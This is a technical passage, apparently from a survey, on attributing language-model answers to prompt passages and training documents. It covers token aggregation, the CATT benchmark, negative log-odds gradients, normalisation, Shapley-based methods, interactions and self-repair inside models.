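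Absolute scores are useful for finding every passage that affected the answer in either direction. Signed scores are better for finding the passages that led to the answer, provided the signs are reliable. But signed scores can cancel, so a passage with token scores of 5 and −5 gets the same total as one that had no effect on the answer. Top-k works much like setting negative scores to zero, because the k highest scores in a long passage rarely include a negative one.

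### Weighting the tokens of the answer

Adding up scores over the answer's tokens gives each token the same weight, so "in" counts as much as "Norway" unless the method first picks out the tokens that depend on the documents, as MIRAGE does.

A plain sum also ignores how later parts of an answer depend on earlier parts. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE to correct this:

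1. Score every earlier sentence, in the prompt or in the answer, for its effect on each sentence of the answer.
2. Set negative scores to zero, then divide the scores for each answer sentence by their total so that they add up to one.
3. Pass the credit that went to earlier answer sentences back to the sentences that influenced them, until all of it reaches the prompt.

If the matrix $A$ holds the shares from the second step, the total credit is

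$$
A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots \;=\; A\,(I-A)^{-1}
$$

where $A$ covers direct effects, $A^2$ covers effects through one intermediate sentence, and so on.

Suppose the model writes "The architect was Edith Marlow. She grew up in Norway." Passage A gets 0.9 of the credit for the first sentence, and passage B gets 0.1. For the second sentence, A gets 0.1, B gets 0.6 and the first sentence gets 0.3. If we count only direct effects on the second sentence, A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.6. CAGE also counts indirect effects through the first sentence, so A gets credit for supplying the name. It adds 0.3 × 0.9 to A and 0.3 × 0.1 to B, which gives 0.37 and 0.63.

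Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using multi-step tasks such as maths problems with written working. They compared CAGE with a plain sum for each of five ways of scoring sentences. When they deleted prompt sentences in order of score, CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, with average improvements of 11% to 16%.

They also measured coverage, the fraction of the necessary sentences in a maths problem that received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE had higher coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons. For example, it raised coverage from 0.26 to 0.44 with deletion-based scores on Llama 3 8B. This measure favours methods that spread credit evenly, though the sentences of a problem may not matter equally.

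### The CATT benchmark

Yu and colleagues built CATT, the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, to find out why gradient methods often miss the training documents that state a fact. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts and varied the training data to see which changes made the sources harder to find.

Each function in the main task returns one fixed value for every input. For example, f7 always returns v7, where both names are new tokens in the model's vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents in seven styles, such as tutorials and test files, with 109 to 170 words each. The test questions have the form "The output of f7(67) is". The documents that teach the facts never use this phrasing or any input from 1 to 100.

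A second task teaches rules for sorting objects. One rule sends luggage with a red strap to a queue called Birch and all other luggage to a queue called Cedar. Each document states the rule and gives eight worked cases. The questions use new nouns, such as "valise", and new combinations of properties, so the model has to apply the rule instead of recalling a case.

The main experiments used 50 facts and varied the number of documents per fact, N, from 1 to 50. The documents for each fact differed in wording. One version of the function task also added a distractor for every document, such as "The output of g7(12) is v7". Each distractor had the same format as the question and ended in the right answer, but described a different function.

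Recall@N, the share of a fact's N documents found in the top N, is 0.02 for a random ranking at every N, or 0.01 with distractors, so scores for different N are comparable. The results for the function task without distractors include:

| Method | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per document | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per document | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
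| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Grad-Dot is the plain dot product of the final model's gradients for the document and the question. TRAK's recall fell most steeply, but much of the drop came from the short vectors it stores, since longer vectors kept recall at 0.51 even with 50 documents per fact.

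Distractors lowered recall more, to 0.01 or less at every N for TRAK and to between 0.01 and 0.18 for EK-FAC. On the sorting rules, no gradient method scored above 0.32 at any N.

BM25, the keyword formula, scored 1.00 on the sorting rules and never fell below 0.89 with distractors. It did well largely because of how the benchmark is designed. A function's name appears only in documents about that function, and each sorting rule has its own property words, which the questions repeat. BM25 would do worse on a question that shares no distinctive words with its source.

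The effect of repetition is also harder to interpret than it appears from the table. Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps at about 1,000, so the model trained on each document 200 times when N was 1 but only four times when N was 50. Influence functions can give low scores to documents that repeat one another, and Recall@N counts those as misses.

### Dilution

Yu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to dilution. A document in the function task has about 240 tokens, and only a few of them indicate what the function returns, so the scores of those few have little effect on an average over the whole document.

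Averaging only the ten highest token scores helps, but often not by much, because the useful tokens may not have high scores in the first place. The cause is the loss that most methods use to calculate gradients. This loss, called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability $p$ that the model gives to the correct token. An alternative is the negative log-odds, which compares $p$ with the probability of all other tokens together:

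$$
L_{\text{CE}} = -\ln p, \qquad L_{\text{nlo}} = -\ln \frac{p}{1-p}
$$

The chain rule gives their gradients:

$$
\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{nlo}} = -\left(\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p}\right)\nabla p = -\frac{1}{p\,(1-p)}\,\nabla p
$$

Dividing one by the other shows that

$$
\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{nlo}}
$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but cross-entropy shrinks the gradient of any token the model predicts confidently. It multiplies the gradient by 0.01 for a token with $p = 0.99$ and by 0.8 for a token with $p = 0.2$.

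A vocabulary of three words makes the difference concrete. The table shows the gradients with respect to the three logits, with the correct word first:

| Probabilities | Cross-entropy gradient | Negative log-odds gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.008, 0.002 | −0.01, 0.008, 0.002 | −1, 0.8, 0.2 |
| 0.20, 0.64, 0.16 | −0.80, 0.64, 0.16 | −1, 0.8, 0.2 |

The negative log-odds gradient is the same for both predictions, while the cross-entropy gradient is 80 times as large for the uncertain one. For any vocabulary, the length of the negative log-odds gradient with respect to the logits stays between 1 and √2.

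Once the model has learned a fact, it confidently predicts the tokens that state it. Cross-entropy therefore gives those tokens very small gradients, while tokens the model still can't predict keep large ones. In one document about a sorting rule, cross-entropy scored the names of items highest, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Negative log-odds scored the words for the correct queue highest, and the document ranked 12th.

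Changing the loss also changes what the score means. With cross-entropy, an influence function estimates the effect of training a little more on the document. If the model already assigns high probability to the fact, more training on it would do little, so a low score is correct. Dropping the factor $1-p$ gives credit to tokens that the model already predicts with high probability. This seems closer to what people want to know when they look for the source of a fact, but the score no longer follows from the derivation of influence functions.

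### The two changes together

The next table shows Grad-Dot's Recall@N for each combination of loss and token selection. The figures come from one model per task, with 50 facts and 50 documents per fact:

| Loss and tokens | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, all tokens | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Cross-entropy, top ten | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Negative log-odds, all tokens | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
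| Negative log-odds, top ten | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

Changing the loss was enough when there were no distractors, but with distractors Grad-Dot needed both changes to find every document. The sorting rules remained difficult even with both changes. Across all the tasks, the two changes together raised the average recall of the six methods by between 35 percentage points (TrackStar) and 72 (Grad-Dot).

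Dilution is only part of the explanation for the results with distractors. A distractor has about 12 tokens, compared with about 240 for the other documents, and taking the mean favours short documents. The sum removes this advantage. Here are the average scores over all values of N for the function task with distractors:

| Method | Cross-entropy, mean | Cross-entropy, sum | Cross-entropy, top ten | Negative log-odds, mean | Negative log-odds, sum | Negative log-odds, top ten |
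|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LoGra | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| TracIn, projected gradients | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

With negative log-odds, switching from the mean to the sum gave most of the improvement that top-ten selection gave, even though the sum still includes every uninformative token. Much of the mean's failure here therefore came from the difference in length.

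Top-ten selection has the opposite bias. It favors longer documents, even if their scores are noisy, because it keeps only the best 4% of their tokens but nearly every token of a distractor. This bias can't explain all of the method's success, because the correct documents also have to rank above documents about other functions, which are just as long.

It is also possible that some distractors contributed to the answers. They train the model to follow the question's exact wording with an answer token, and each one ends in the same token as the fact it accompanies. CATT counts them as wrong because they don't state the fact, regardless of whether retraining without them would change the answer.

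TRAK ranked a distractor first for every question because its scores include a factor of one minus the average token probability. This factor was 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors but only 0.007 to 0.009 for the documents that stated the facts.

Chang and colleagues had tried several functions for calculating gradients and found instead that ordinary loss gradients worked best. This is probably because their model assigned much lower probabilities to its training text. The factor $1-p$ in TRAK was between 0.6 and 1.0 for their texts, so the average token probability was at most 0.4. In CATT, the corresponding probability was above 0.99 for documents that state a fact. Removing the factor should matter most when a model has nearly memorised its training data, as CATT's models had.

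Negative log-odds can also give too much weight to tokens that are easy to predict for reasons unrelated to the fact, such as the second half of a common word.

### Choosing k

Recall in CATT was high for a range of small values of k and then fell gradually as more tokens were included. On the function task, recall was similar whether k was 3 or 10. The sorting rules needed more tokens. EK-FAC's recall on them was 0.47 with the top three and 0.55 with the top ten. Attention scores seem to behave similarly. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of tokens that AttnTrace averages in each 100-word passage, values from 5 to 10 worked best.

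These numbers may not apply to other documents. A fact spread over several sentences needs a larger k, but k should not exceed the length of the shortest source, or the method will average different numbers of tokens for different sources. Choosing k properly requires questions with known sources, which are rarely available. Yu and colleagues suggest that future methods set the number of tokens separately for each document. Until then, users can check whether a source stays near the top for several values of k.

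Top-k also takes more storage or computation than a sum. A method that sums over tokens can store a single gradient vector per document and reuse it for every question. With top-k, the tokens that count depend on the question, so the method needs separate information for each token. Calculating token scores made projected-gradient methods, which include LoGra and TrackStar, take about 2.5 times as long, and EK-FAC about 45% longer. Changing the loss avoids this problem, because a sum of negative log-odds gradients still fits in one vector per document.

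CATT is also limited because every answer is a single token and each model learned only one task. The training damaged the models' general knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a test with questions from many subjects, accuracy fell from 49.5% to between 19.7% and 33.9%. Results for such narrowly trained models may not hold for a model trained on a broad mixture of text.

### Results on real facts

Yu and colleagues also tested the two changes on FTRACE-TREX, which consists of facts and sentences from Wikipedia. They trained mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, on 1.56 million examples made by hiding words in these sentences. They then chose 50 facts that the model had learned, removed the 11,522 highest-ranked examples (0.7% of the data) and trained the model again with eight different random seeds. The table shows the average fall in accuracy on the 50 facts, in percentage points:

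| Method | Original score | Negative log-odds, all tokens | Negative log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | No token scores |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Grad-Dot | 7 | 22 | 23 |

Negative log-odds helped all three methods, so its benefit isn't limited to invented facts. Top-ten selection made little difference. The training examples are single sentences, so there is probably less dilution than in a 240-token document.

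Before calculating the scores, Yu and colleagues left out the formatting tokens that surround every answer. The model predicts these almost perfectly, so negative log-odds would have given them far more weight than cross-entropy would. Anyone who uses negative log-odds on other data will have to look for similar tokens.

Removing every example that stated one of the 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing the examples that BM25 chose, which included 76% of the fact-stating examples, lowered it by 15 points. Removing the examples that TRAK chose with negative log-odds, which included only 24% of the fact-stating examples, lowered it by 40 points.

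This is partly because the gradient methods found examples that teach a type of fact. With negative log-odds, removing the examples they selected also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type by 8 to 15 points, while accuracy on other types of fact changed by at most 4 points. If the aim is to find the text that states a fact, these examples count as errors, even though the model relied on them.

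### Dividing by length

Taking the mean removes the sum's bias towards long sources, but it also discards the total amount of evidence. An article with five relevant paragraphs and five irrelevant ones can score lower than a single relevant sentence, even though removing the article might change the answer more.

In CATT's measurements, the effect of choosing the mean or the sum depends on how much the sources differ in length. Without distractors, all the documents had similar lengths, and Grad-Dot with negative log-odds scored 0.99 with either the mean or the sum. With distractors, it scored 0.05 with the mean and 0.85 with the sum. The sum would do badly if the irrelevant documents were the long ones.

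Sums, means, and top-ten scores all handle repetition poorly. Chang and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly identified "Présent" as an English word. The third-ranked training text kept repeating a notice that an entry was only available in English and other languages. The sum increases with each repetition. The mean doesn't correct for this because nearly all of the text is repetition, and a top-ten score could include the same word ten times.

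### Dividing by the sum of absolute scores

Another option is to divide the scores of all sources by the sum of their absolute values, so that each score becomes a share. This doesn't change the ranking for a single answer token, but if the method then combines scores across several tokens, it prevents one token with unusually large scores from determining the result.

Suppose passages A and B score 20 and 10 for one word of the answer, and 1 and 3 for each of two other words. The totals are 22 for A and 16 for B, so A ranks first. Dividing each score by the two passages' combined score for that word gives A shares of 0.67, 0.25 and 0.25, and B shares of 0.33, 0.75 and 0.75. The shares add up to 1.17 for A and 1.83 for B, so B now ranks first.

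The shares no longer show how much a word depended on the prompt. Scores of 0.01 and 0.03 give the same shares as scores of 1 and 3, even if the model would have written the word without either passage. One reasonable fix is to leave out words with very small scores before computing the shares.

The absolute values in the divisor matter when scores can be negative. Scores of 3 and −2.9 add up to 0.1, and dividing by that would turn them into 30 and −29. Dividing by 5.9, the sum of the absolute values, gives 0.51 and −0.49.

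Walker and Ewetz measured the effect of this step in CAGE, where setting negative scores to zero first makes the sum and the absolute sum the same. They used 100 questions that require several steps. The measure is the average probability of the original output as more and more prompt sentences are deleted, so lower is better:

| Scores from deletion | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.214 | 0.180 |
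| Negative scores set to zero | 0.212 | 0.183 |
| Negative scores set to zero, then divided by the sum | 0.186 | 0.139 |

Dividing by the sum accounted for nearly all of the improvement here, though setting negative scores to zero also helped the 14-billion-parameter model on a second measure. When the scores came from attention multiplied by integrated gradients, neither step made much difference. CAGE multiplies scores along chains of sentences, so large values can grow at every step. Dividing by the sum may help less in methods that don't multiply scores this way.

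### Dot product and cosine similarity

Dividing each gradient by its length turns the dot product into cosine similarity. Suppose the question's gradient is (1, 0), and two documents have gradients of (10, 10) and (2, 0). The dot products are 10 and 2, so the document with the larger gradient ranks first. The cosine similarities are 0.71 and 1, so the order reverses.

Cosine similarity removes the advantage of large gradients. It also removes the difference between summing and averaging over tokens, because dividing a gradient by the number of tokens doesn't change its direction. But a large gradient can mean that a document would change the model more, so in theory cosine similarity could rank documents with large effects too low.

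When Chang and colleagues searched 365 million training passages, some of them 2,048 tokens long, the dot product often returned long, irrelevant passages. The mean reciprocal rank of texts stating the relevant fact was 0.003 with the dot product and 0.252 with cosine similarity. Training for one more step on the top-ranked passages raised the answer's probability by 1.95 percentage points with cosine similarity, but only 0.04 with the dot product. On Wikipedia sentences, which vary less in length, switching from the dot product to cosine similarity raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.064 to 0.266.

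The results from CATT are more mixed. With cross-entropy and no distractors, cosine similarity scored 0.08 on average and the dot product 0.07, so rescaling the gradients made almost no difference while the useful tokens were obscured by the loss. With negative log-odds and distractors, TracIn's average recall over whole documents was 0.72 with cosine similarity and 0.06 without it.

TrackStar also uses cosine similarity, but it scored only 0.13 with distractors even after both changes. It divides by the length of the whole document's gradient, and selecting the top ten tokens afterwards doesn't undo this. Yu and colleagues suspect the division gives short documents too much weight, but they haven't checked.

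### Putting different signals on one scale

Combining two kinds of signal, such as attention weights and gradients, requires a common scale. A z-score subtracts the average score over all sources and divides by the standard deviation. A rank keeps only the order. In this invented example, the rank score is the number of other passages that a passage beats:

| Passage | Attention | Gradient | Raw sum | Sum of z-scores | Sum of rank scores |
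|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 40 | 40.30 | 1.69 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 5 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 45 | 45.05 | 0.23 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 2 | 2.02 | −2.16 | 0 |

The raw sum gives the same ranking as the gradient because the gradient scores are so much larger. The z-scores put passage 1 first, since it scored nearly as high as the best passage on both signals. Ranks give a three-way tie because they don't show how close the scores were.

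A z-score removes differences in scale but also discards the overall level of a signal. If no passage affected the answer, small random differences between the scores still become z-scores of ordinary size. One extreme score can also inflate the standard deviation and push the other passages' z-scores close together, which can't happen with ranks.

The closest measurements are those by Vitel and Chhabra on combining layers, where voting helped TracIn but usually hurt cosine scores.

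Rescaling can't correct a signal that puts the passages in the wrong order. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, compared passages by the average rank of their tokens among the k highest-scoring tokens, so the scale of each method's scores didn't matter. They still found strong position effects. When a prompt contained two passages, attention scores tended to favour the earlier one and integrated gradients the later one. Combining the two signals might cancel some of this bias, but it could also hide a real difference between the passages.

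## When sources or components interact

Most of the methods so far treat the joint effect of several sources as the sum of their separate scores. That works if each source has the same effect whatever else is in the prompt. But a sum can't show that two passages repeat each other, or that one is useless without the other.

Two idealised cases show the problem precisely. In both, the prompt has two passages, and $f$ is the probability of the answer "Norway". The variable $a$ is 1 when the first passage is present and 0 when it is absent, and $b$ is defined the same way for the second passage.

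- **Either passage suffices.** Both say that Edith Marlow grew up in Norway, so $f = 1-(1-a)(1-b)$. The passages are redundant.
- **The answer needs both.** One names the architect and the other says where she grew up, so $f = ab$. The passages are complementary.

With both passages present, $f$ is 1 in both cases. In the first case, removing either passage leaves $f$ at 1, so both leave-one-out scores are 0. In the second, removing either passage lowers $f$ to 0, so both scores are 1. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $1-b$ in the first case and $b$ in the second. At $b=1$, these gradients are 0 and 1, the same as the leave-one-out scores.

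Three other methods give each passage one half in both cases:

- **Shapley values** add the passages to an empty prompt in random order. With redundant passages, the first one added raises $f$ from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. With complementary passages, the second one added makes all the difference. Each passage comes first half of the time, so each gets one half.
- **Integrated gradients** from zero moves $a$ and $b$ together from 0 to 1. The scores are $\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac12$ and $\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac12$.
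- **A linear fit** to the four possible prompts gives each passage its average effect. A redundant passage has an effect of 1 without the other and 0 with it, and a complementary passage has the reverse.

The constant in the linear fit does differ, at 0.25 for redundant passages and −0.25 for complementary ones, but a ranking uses only the weights. To tell the cases apart, one can compute the pairwise interaction:

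$$
I_{ab} \;=\; f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)
$$

This is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the redundant passages and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the complementary ones. It is zero when the effects add up. For library passages A and B, with C left out, it is 0.92 − 0.02 − 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.30, so they are complementary.

The sign of an interaction can depend on whether it is measured in probabilities or log-probabilities. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.1 with neither of two passages, 0.3 with either one alone and 0.6 with both. The interaction is +0.1 in probabilities, which makes the passages look complementary, but −0.41 in log-probabilities, which makes them look redundant.

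*CUE-R* (2026) removed two supporting passages from a prompt, separately and together, and found that removing both did far more damage than removing either one. It describes this as joint dependence, but if the answer strictly needed both passages, removing one would do as much damage as removing both. A joint loss greater than the sum of the two separate losses would mean that each passage can partly replace the other.

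### The Shapley value and its cost

For $n$ sources, the Shapley value of source $i$ is

$$
\phi_i \;=\; \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]
$$

where $N$ is the set of all sources. The fraction is the probability that exactly the sources in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. The values add up to the difference between $f$ with all the sources and $f$ with none.

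Identical passages therefore share the credit equally, which can distort a ranking. If five passages state the same fact and any one of them would raise $f$ by 1, each gets 0.2. A passage that makes an independent contribution of 0.3 would rank above all five.

Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating $f$ on every subset of sources, about a million evaluations for 20 sources and more than $10^{60}$ for 200. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes the calculation as feasible only for a small number of retrieved documents.

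The usual alternative is to sample random orders. *Shapley Context Pruning* gives an error bound for this method. With ten sources and a value between 0 and 1, about 1,200 orders are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every estimate is within 0.1 of the true Shapley value. Each order takes about ten evaluations.

The bound is for the worst case, but sampling error mattered in practice too. In one of the paper's tests, Shapley rankings overtook leave-one-out only with about 400 sampled orders. Each evaluation was fast because it used a small network trained to separate supporting sentences from irrelevant ones. Running a language model thousands of times for each answer would take far longer.

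### TokenShapley

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, also avoid running the language model on subsets. They replace it with a nearest-neighbour vote, for which exact Shapley values are quick to compute:

1. For each token in the prompt's passages, turn the text before it into a vector. Store the vector together with the token. For "Norway" in passage B, the text would be "Edith Marlow grew up in".
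2. For the answer token to explain, make a vector from the question and the answer so far.
3. Give a subset of the stored tokens a value of 1 if its entries closest to that vector vote for the answer token, and 0 otherwise.
4. Compute each stored token's Shapley value under this rule, then add up the values for each passage.

In the experiments, only the closest entry votes. Suppose the three closest entries are, from nearest to farthest, "Norway", "Sweden" and "Norway". A subset has a value of 1 if its closest entry is a "Norway" and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values, in the same order, are 0.83, −0.17 and 0.33. The second "Norway" gets some credit because it would be the closest entry if the other two were missing.

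A stored token can get a positive score only if it matches the answer token. Passage A never mentions Norway, so it can't get credit for that word, even if the model needed the passage. TokenShapley can share credit between passages that repeat an answer, but it can't find complementary passages that lack the answer's words. Its scores are Shapley values for the vote, which may work quite differently from the language model.

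The results with Mistral-7B include the accuracy at finding the source passage on two datasets, and the fall in log-probability after removing the top-ranked sentences from news articles that the model had summarised:

| Method | QuoteSum, accuracy | VERI-GRAN, accuracy | News summaries, drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state similarity | 80.7 | 71.3 | 0.30 |
| ContextCite, 8 masks | Not tested | Not tested | 0.91 |
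| ContextCite, 64 masks | Not tested | Not tested | 1.48 |
| TokenShapley | 92.2 | 84.8 | 1.33 |

Phukan and colleagues themselves reported higher figures for hidden-state similarity, which would reduce TokenShapley's lead to about 2 and 7 points. ContextCite with 64 masks had a larger drop on the summaries, even though it fits a plain weighted sum. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to ContextCite being fitted to the same quantity the test measures.

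### RISE gives duplicates no credit

RISE starts from the view that repeating a statement shouldn't make it look more important. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, score each part of the prompt by the information it adds to everything else there:

$$
\text{RISE}(s) \;=\; \frac{I(s;\,T \mid C \setminus \{s\})}{\sum_{r} I(r;\,T \mid C \setminus \{r\}) + \varepsilon}
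$$

Here $T$ is the model's next-token prediction and $C$ is the set of all prompt parts. $I$ is conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing $s$ reduces uncertainty about $T$ when the other parts are known. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

If two passages are identical, neither adds information to the other, so both score zero, as they would under leave-one-out. The score is reasonable for measuring what only one source provides, but poor for finding where an answer came from, because duplicate passages that state the answer drop out of the ranking.

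The paper isn't consistent about this. In one example, two people give the same directions to a café, and the text says the first should get most of the credit and the second almost none, but the formula gives both zero. A proposition also states that adding a redundant part leaves all the original scores unchanged, which can't be true of the part it duplicates.

In tests on 30 prompts with GPT-2, RISE and leave-one-out had identical averages and standard deviations on both measures, so RISE showed no advantage. A separate test on 20 questions measured how much each method split credit among duplicates. Lower scores are better, and attention scored 0.29, RISE 0.50 and a method based on removals 0.73.

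RISE looked better in one example, where the removal method gave 92% of the credit to the question. RISE gave the question almost none and spread the credit over the rest of the prompt. Methods for ranking sources can avoid this more simply by never removing the question.

### A test with planted evidence

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, trained a model on examples with known interactions. The model reads a short request and picks one of several options, such as setting a calendar entry. They added five invented words to its training data:

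- One word determined an option by itself.
- Two interchangeable words determined a second option.
- Two words determined a third option only when they appeared together.

The model learned all three rules. Each request had at most eight words or spans, so Brom and Weigang could delete every combination of them and compute the interactions exactly, in log-odds.

Learning a rule didn't always produce the expected interactions. The interchangeable words interacted negatively, as expected, in every test case, but the third rule produced its expected pattern in only 3% to 6% of its cases, partly because each word already had some effect alone. Brom and Weigang therefore used only the interchangeable words to compare methods for detecting interactions.

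The comparison rounded the model's probabilities to two decimals, as some commercial systems do. The best method was the Shapley interaction index, which averages the pairwise interaction over subsets of the other words. For library passages A and B, the interaction is 0.30 without C and 0.32 with C, so the index is 0.31. The F1 scores for labelling the type of evidence were:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
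| Shapley interaction index | 0.901 |
| HEDGE, which groups words hierarchically | 0.889 |
| Leave-one-out effect minus the word's effect alone | 0.773 |
| Bayesian model of words and pairs | 0.300 |

The third method needs only about two model runs per source. In the idealised cases, the leave-one-out effect minus the effect alone is 0 − 1 = −1 for redundant passages and 1 − 0 = +1 for complementary ones. With more than two sources, this difference adds up all the interactions that involve a given source, so it shows that the source interacts but not with which others.

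Brom and Weigang also fitted a model that combined the effects of single words and pairs. It explained a median of 86% to 93% of the variation across all combinations, so interactions among three or more words mattered little. But their inputs were very short. A prompt with 200 sentences has 19,900 pairs, and the answer to a question that requires four facts could depend on a group larger than a pair.

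### Self-repair inside the model

Components of a model interact too. When researchers switch off an attention head or MLP block, other components sometimes compensate, so the output changes less than expected, an effect called self-repair. For example, some heads suppress a signal from earlier layers, and suppress it less when it weakens. Normalisation layers can also scale up whatever remains.

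*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes another form, which occurs within a single attention head. Suppose the head attends equally to two tokens that carry the same information. Its weights on three tokens are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the tokens' values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1.

If we remove the first token's attention score before the softmax, all the weight moves to the second token and the output is still 1. The output changes only if we remove both scores. The tokens are therefore redundant, as two passages might be if they stated the same fact.

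The gradient has the same problem. Let $z$ be the answer's logit, $s_j$ the weight on token $j$, and $g_j$ the gradient of $z$ with respect to that weight. The gradient with respect to the attention score $a_j$ is

$$
\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} \;=\; s_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k s_k\, g_k\Big)
$$

If all the tokens with substantial weight have the same $g$, the average equals $g_j$ and the gradient is zero. The queries and keys that directed the head's attention to these tokens then get no credit. The tokens can still get credit for the information in their value vectors, which takes a different path through the head.

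GIM (gradient interaction modifications) shares two changes to the backward pass with AttnLRP, one at normalisation layers and one where the model multiplies two quantities. It also adds a new change, recomputing the attention weights with a higher softmax temperature, which spreads them more evenly.

Suppose the attention scores are 4, 4 and 0, and the values of $g$ are 1, 1 and 0. The weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the formula gives 0.0045 for the first token. At a temperature of 2, the formula gives 0.030, because the third token's weight rises to 0.063, which is enough that the terms no longer nearly cancel.

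Edin and colleagues tested seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on six datasets. They first checked how common this kind of self-repair is by removing the two largest attention scores separately and together. Removing both together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects.

They then removed input tokens in order of score and measured the average fall in the model's output. A larger fall is better. The results for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, include:

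| Method | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | Not tested |
| GIM | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

GIM had the best result for most combinations of model and dataset, but its lead over AttnLRP was usually small. The two changes it shares with AttnLRP account for much of its advantage over input times gradient. The temperature change helped most models but sometimes hurt Qwen-2.5 1.5B, whose gradients were about a hundred times as large as those of the others. Edin and colleagues say they can't be sure that GIM's better scores come from correcting self-repair, because changing the temperature affects the gradients in other ways.

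One defense of giving credit to redundant components uses Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. If two soldiers fire at once and either shot alone would have killed the prisoner, both soldiers are responsible, even though removing one would not have saved him. The same argument applies to two passages that state the same fact, if the model used both, but not to a backup component that becomes active only after another is switched off.

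### Better estimates of ablation

An earlier method, AtP*, deals with a related failure in attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing a component's output. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that attribution patching misses many important queries and keys when attention is saturated.

Suppose an attention head has scores of 8 and 0 for two tokens, so the first token gets a weight of 0.9997. Replacing that token's key lowers its score to 0 and its weight to 0.5. The softmax is almost flat at the original scores, so a linear estimate from the gradient gives a fall of only 0.003. AtP* recomputes the attention weights with the new key, multiplies the change in each weight by the gradient with respect to that weight, and uses the linear estimate only for the rest of the model. The full correction takes less computation than two forward passes.

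AtP* would still give zero in the example of two tokens with equal values, because moving weight from one to the other leaves the output unchanged. AtP* estimates the effect of an ablation more accurately, whereas GIM is designed to give credit that a single ablation would not show.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a more selective correction. The method scores all attention heads with attribution patching, flags the estimates that look unreliable, and adds a second-order term only for those heads. Second-order terms can capture interactions. In the two idealised cases, the second derivative with respect to $a$ and $b$ equals the pairwise interaction, which is −1 in the first case and +1 in the second.

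### Curvature between layers

Influence functions that add up separate scores for each layer leave out the curvature that links the layers. This curvature is large when changes to two layers have similar effects on the model's outputs.

Ignoring the curvature between layers can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has two layers with one parameter each. The curvature is 1 for each parameter and 0.5 between them, and the query gradient is (1, 0). One document has the gradient (1, 1) and another has (0.5, −0.5). Treating the layers separately gives scores of 1 and 0.5, so the first document ranks higher. Using the full curvature matrix gives scores of 0.67 and 1, so the second document ranks higher. The second document's changes to the two layers partly offset each other, so they disturb the fit to the other training data less.

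Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how much this and other shortcuts lower the LDS of influence scores in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They retrained the networks about 5,000 times per setting and compared the LDS at each stage, from the exact Hessian to K-FAC. Ignoring curvature between layers accounted for 9% of the total loss in LDS at depth 1, 25% at depth 4 and 26% at depth 8.

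In the deepest networks, its share also grew with training, from 13% after 10 passes through the data to 47% after 1,000. The total varied too, so the loss from this step didn't necessarily grow by the same factor.

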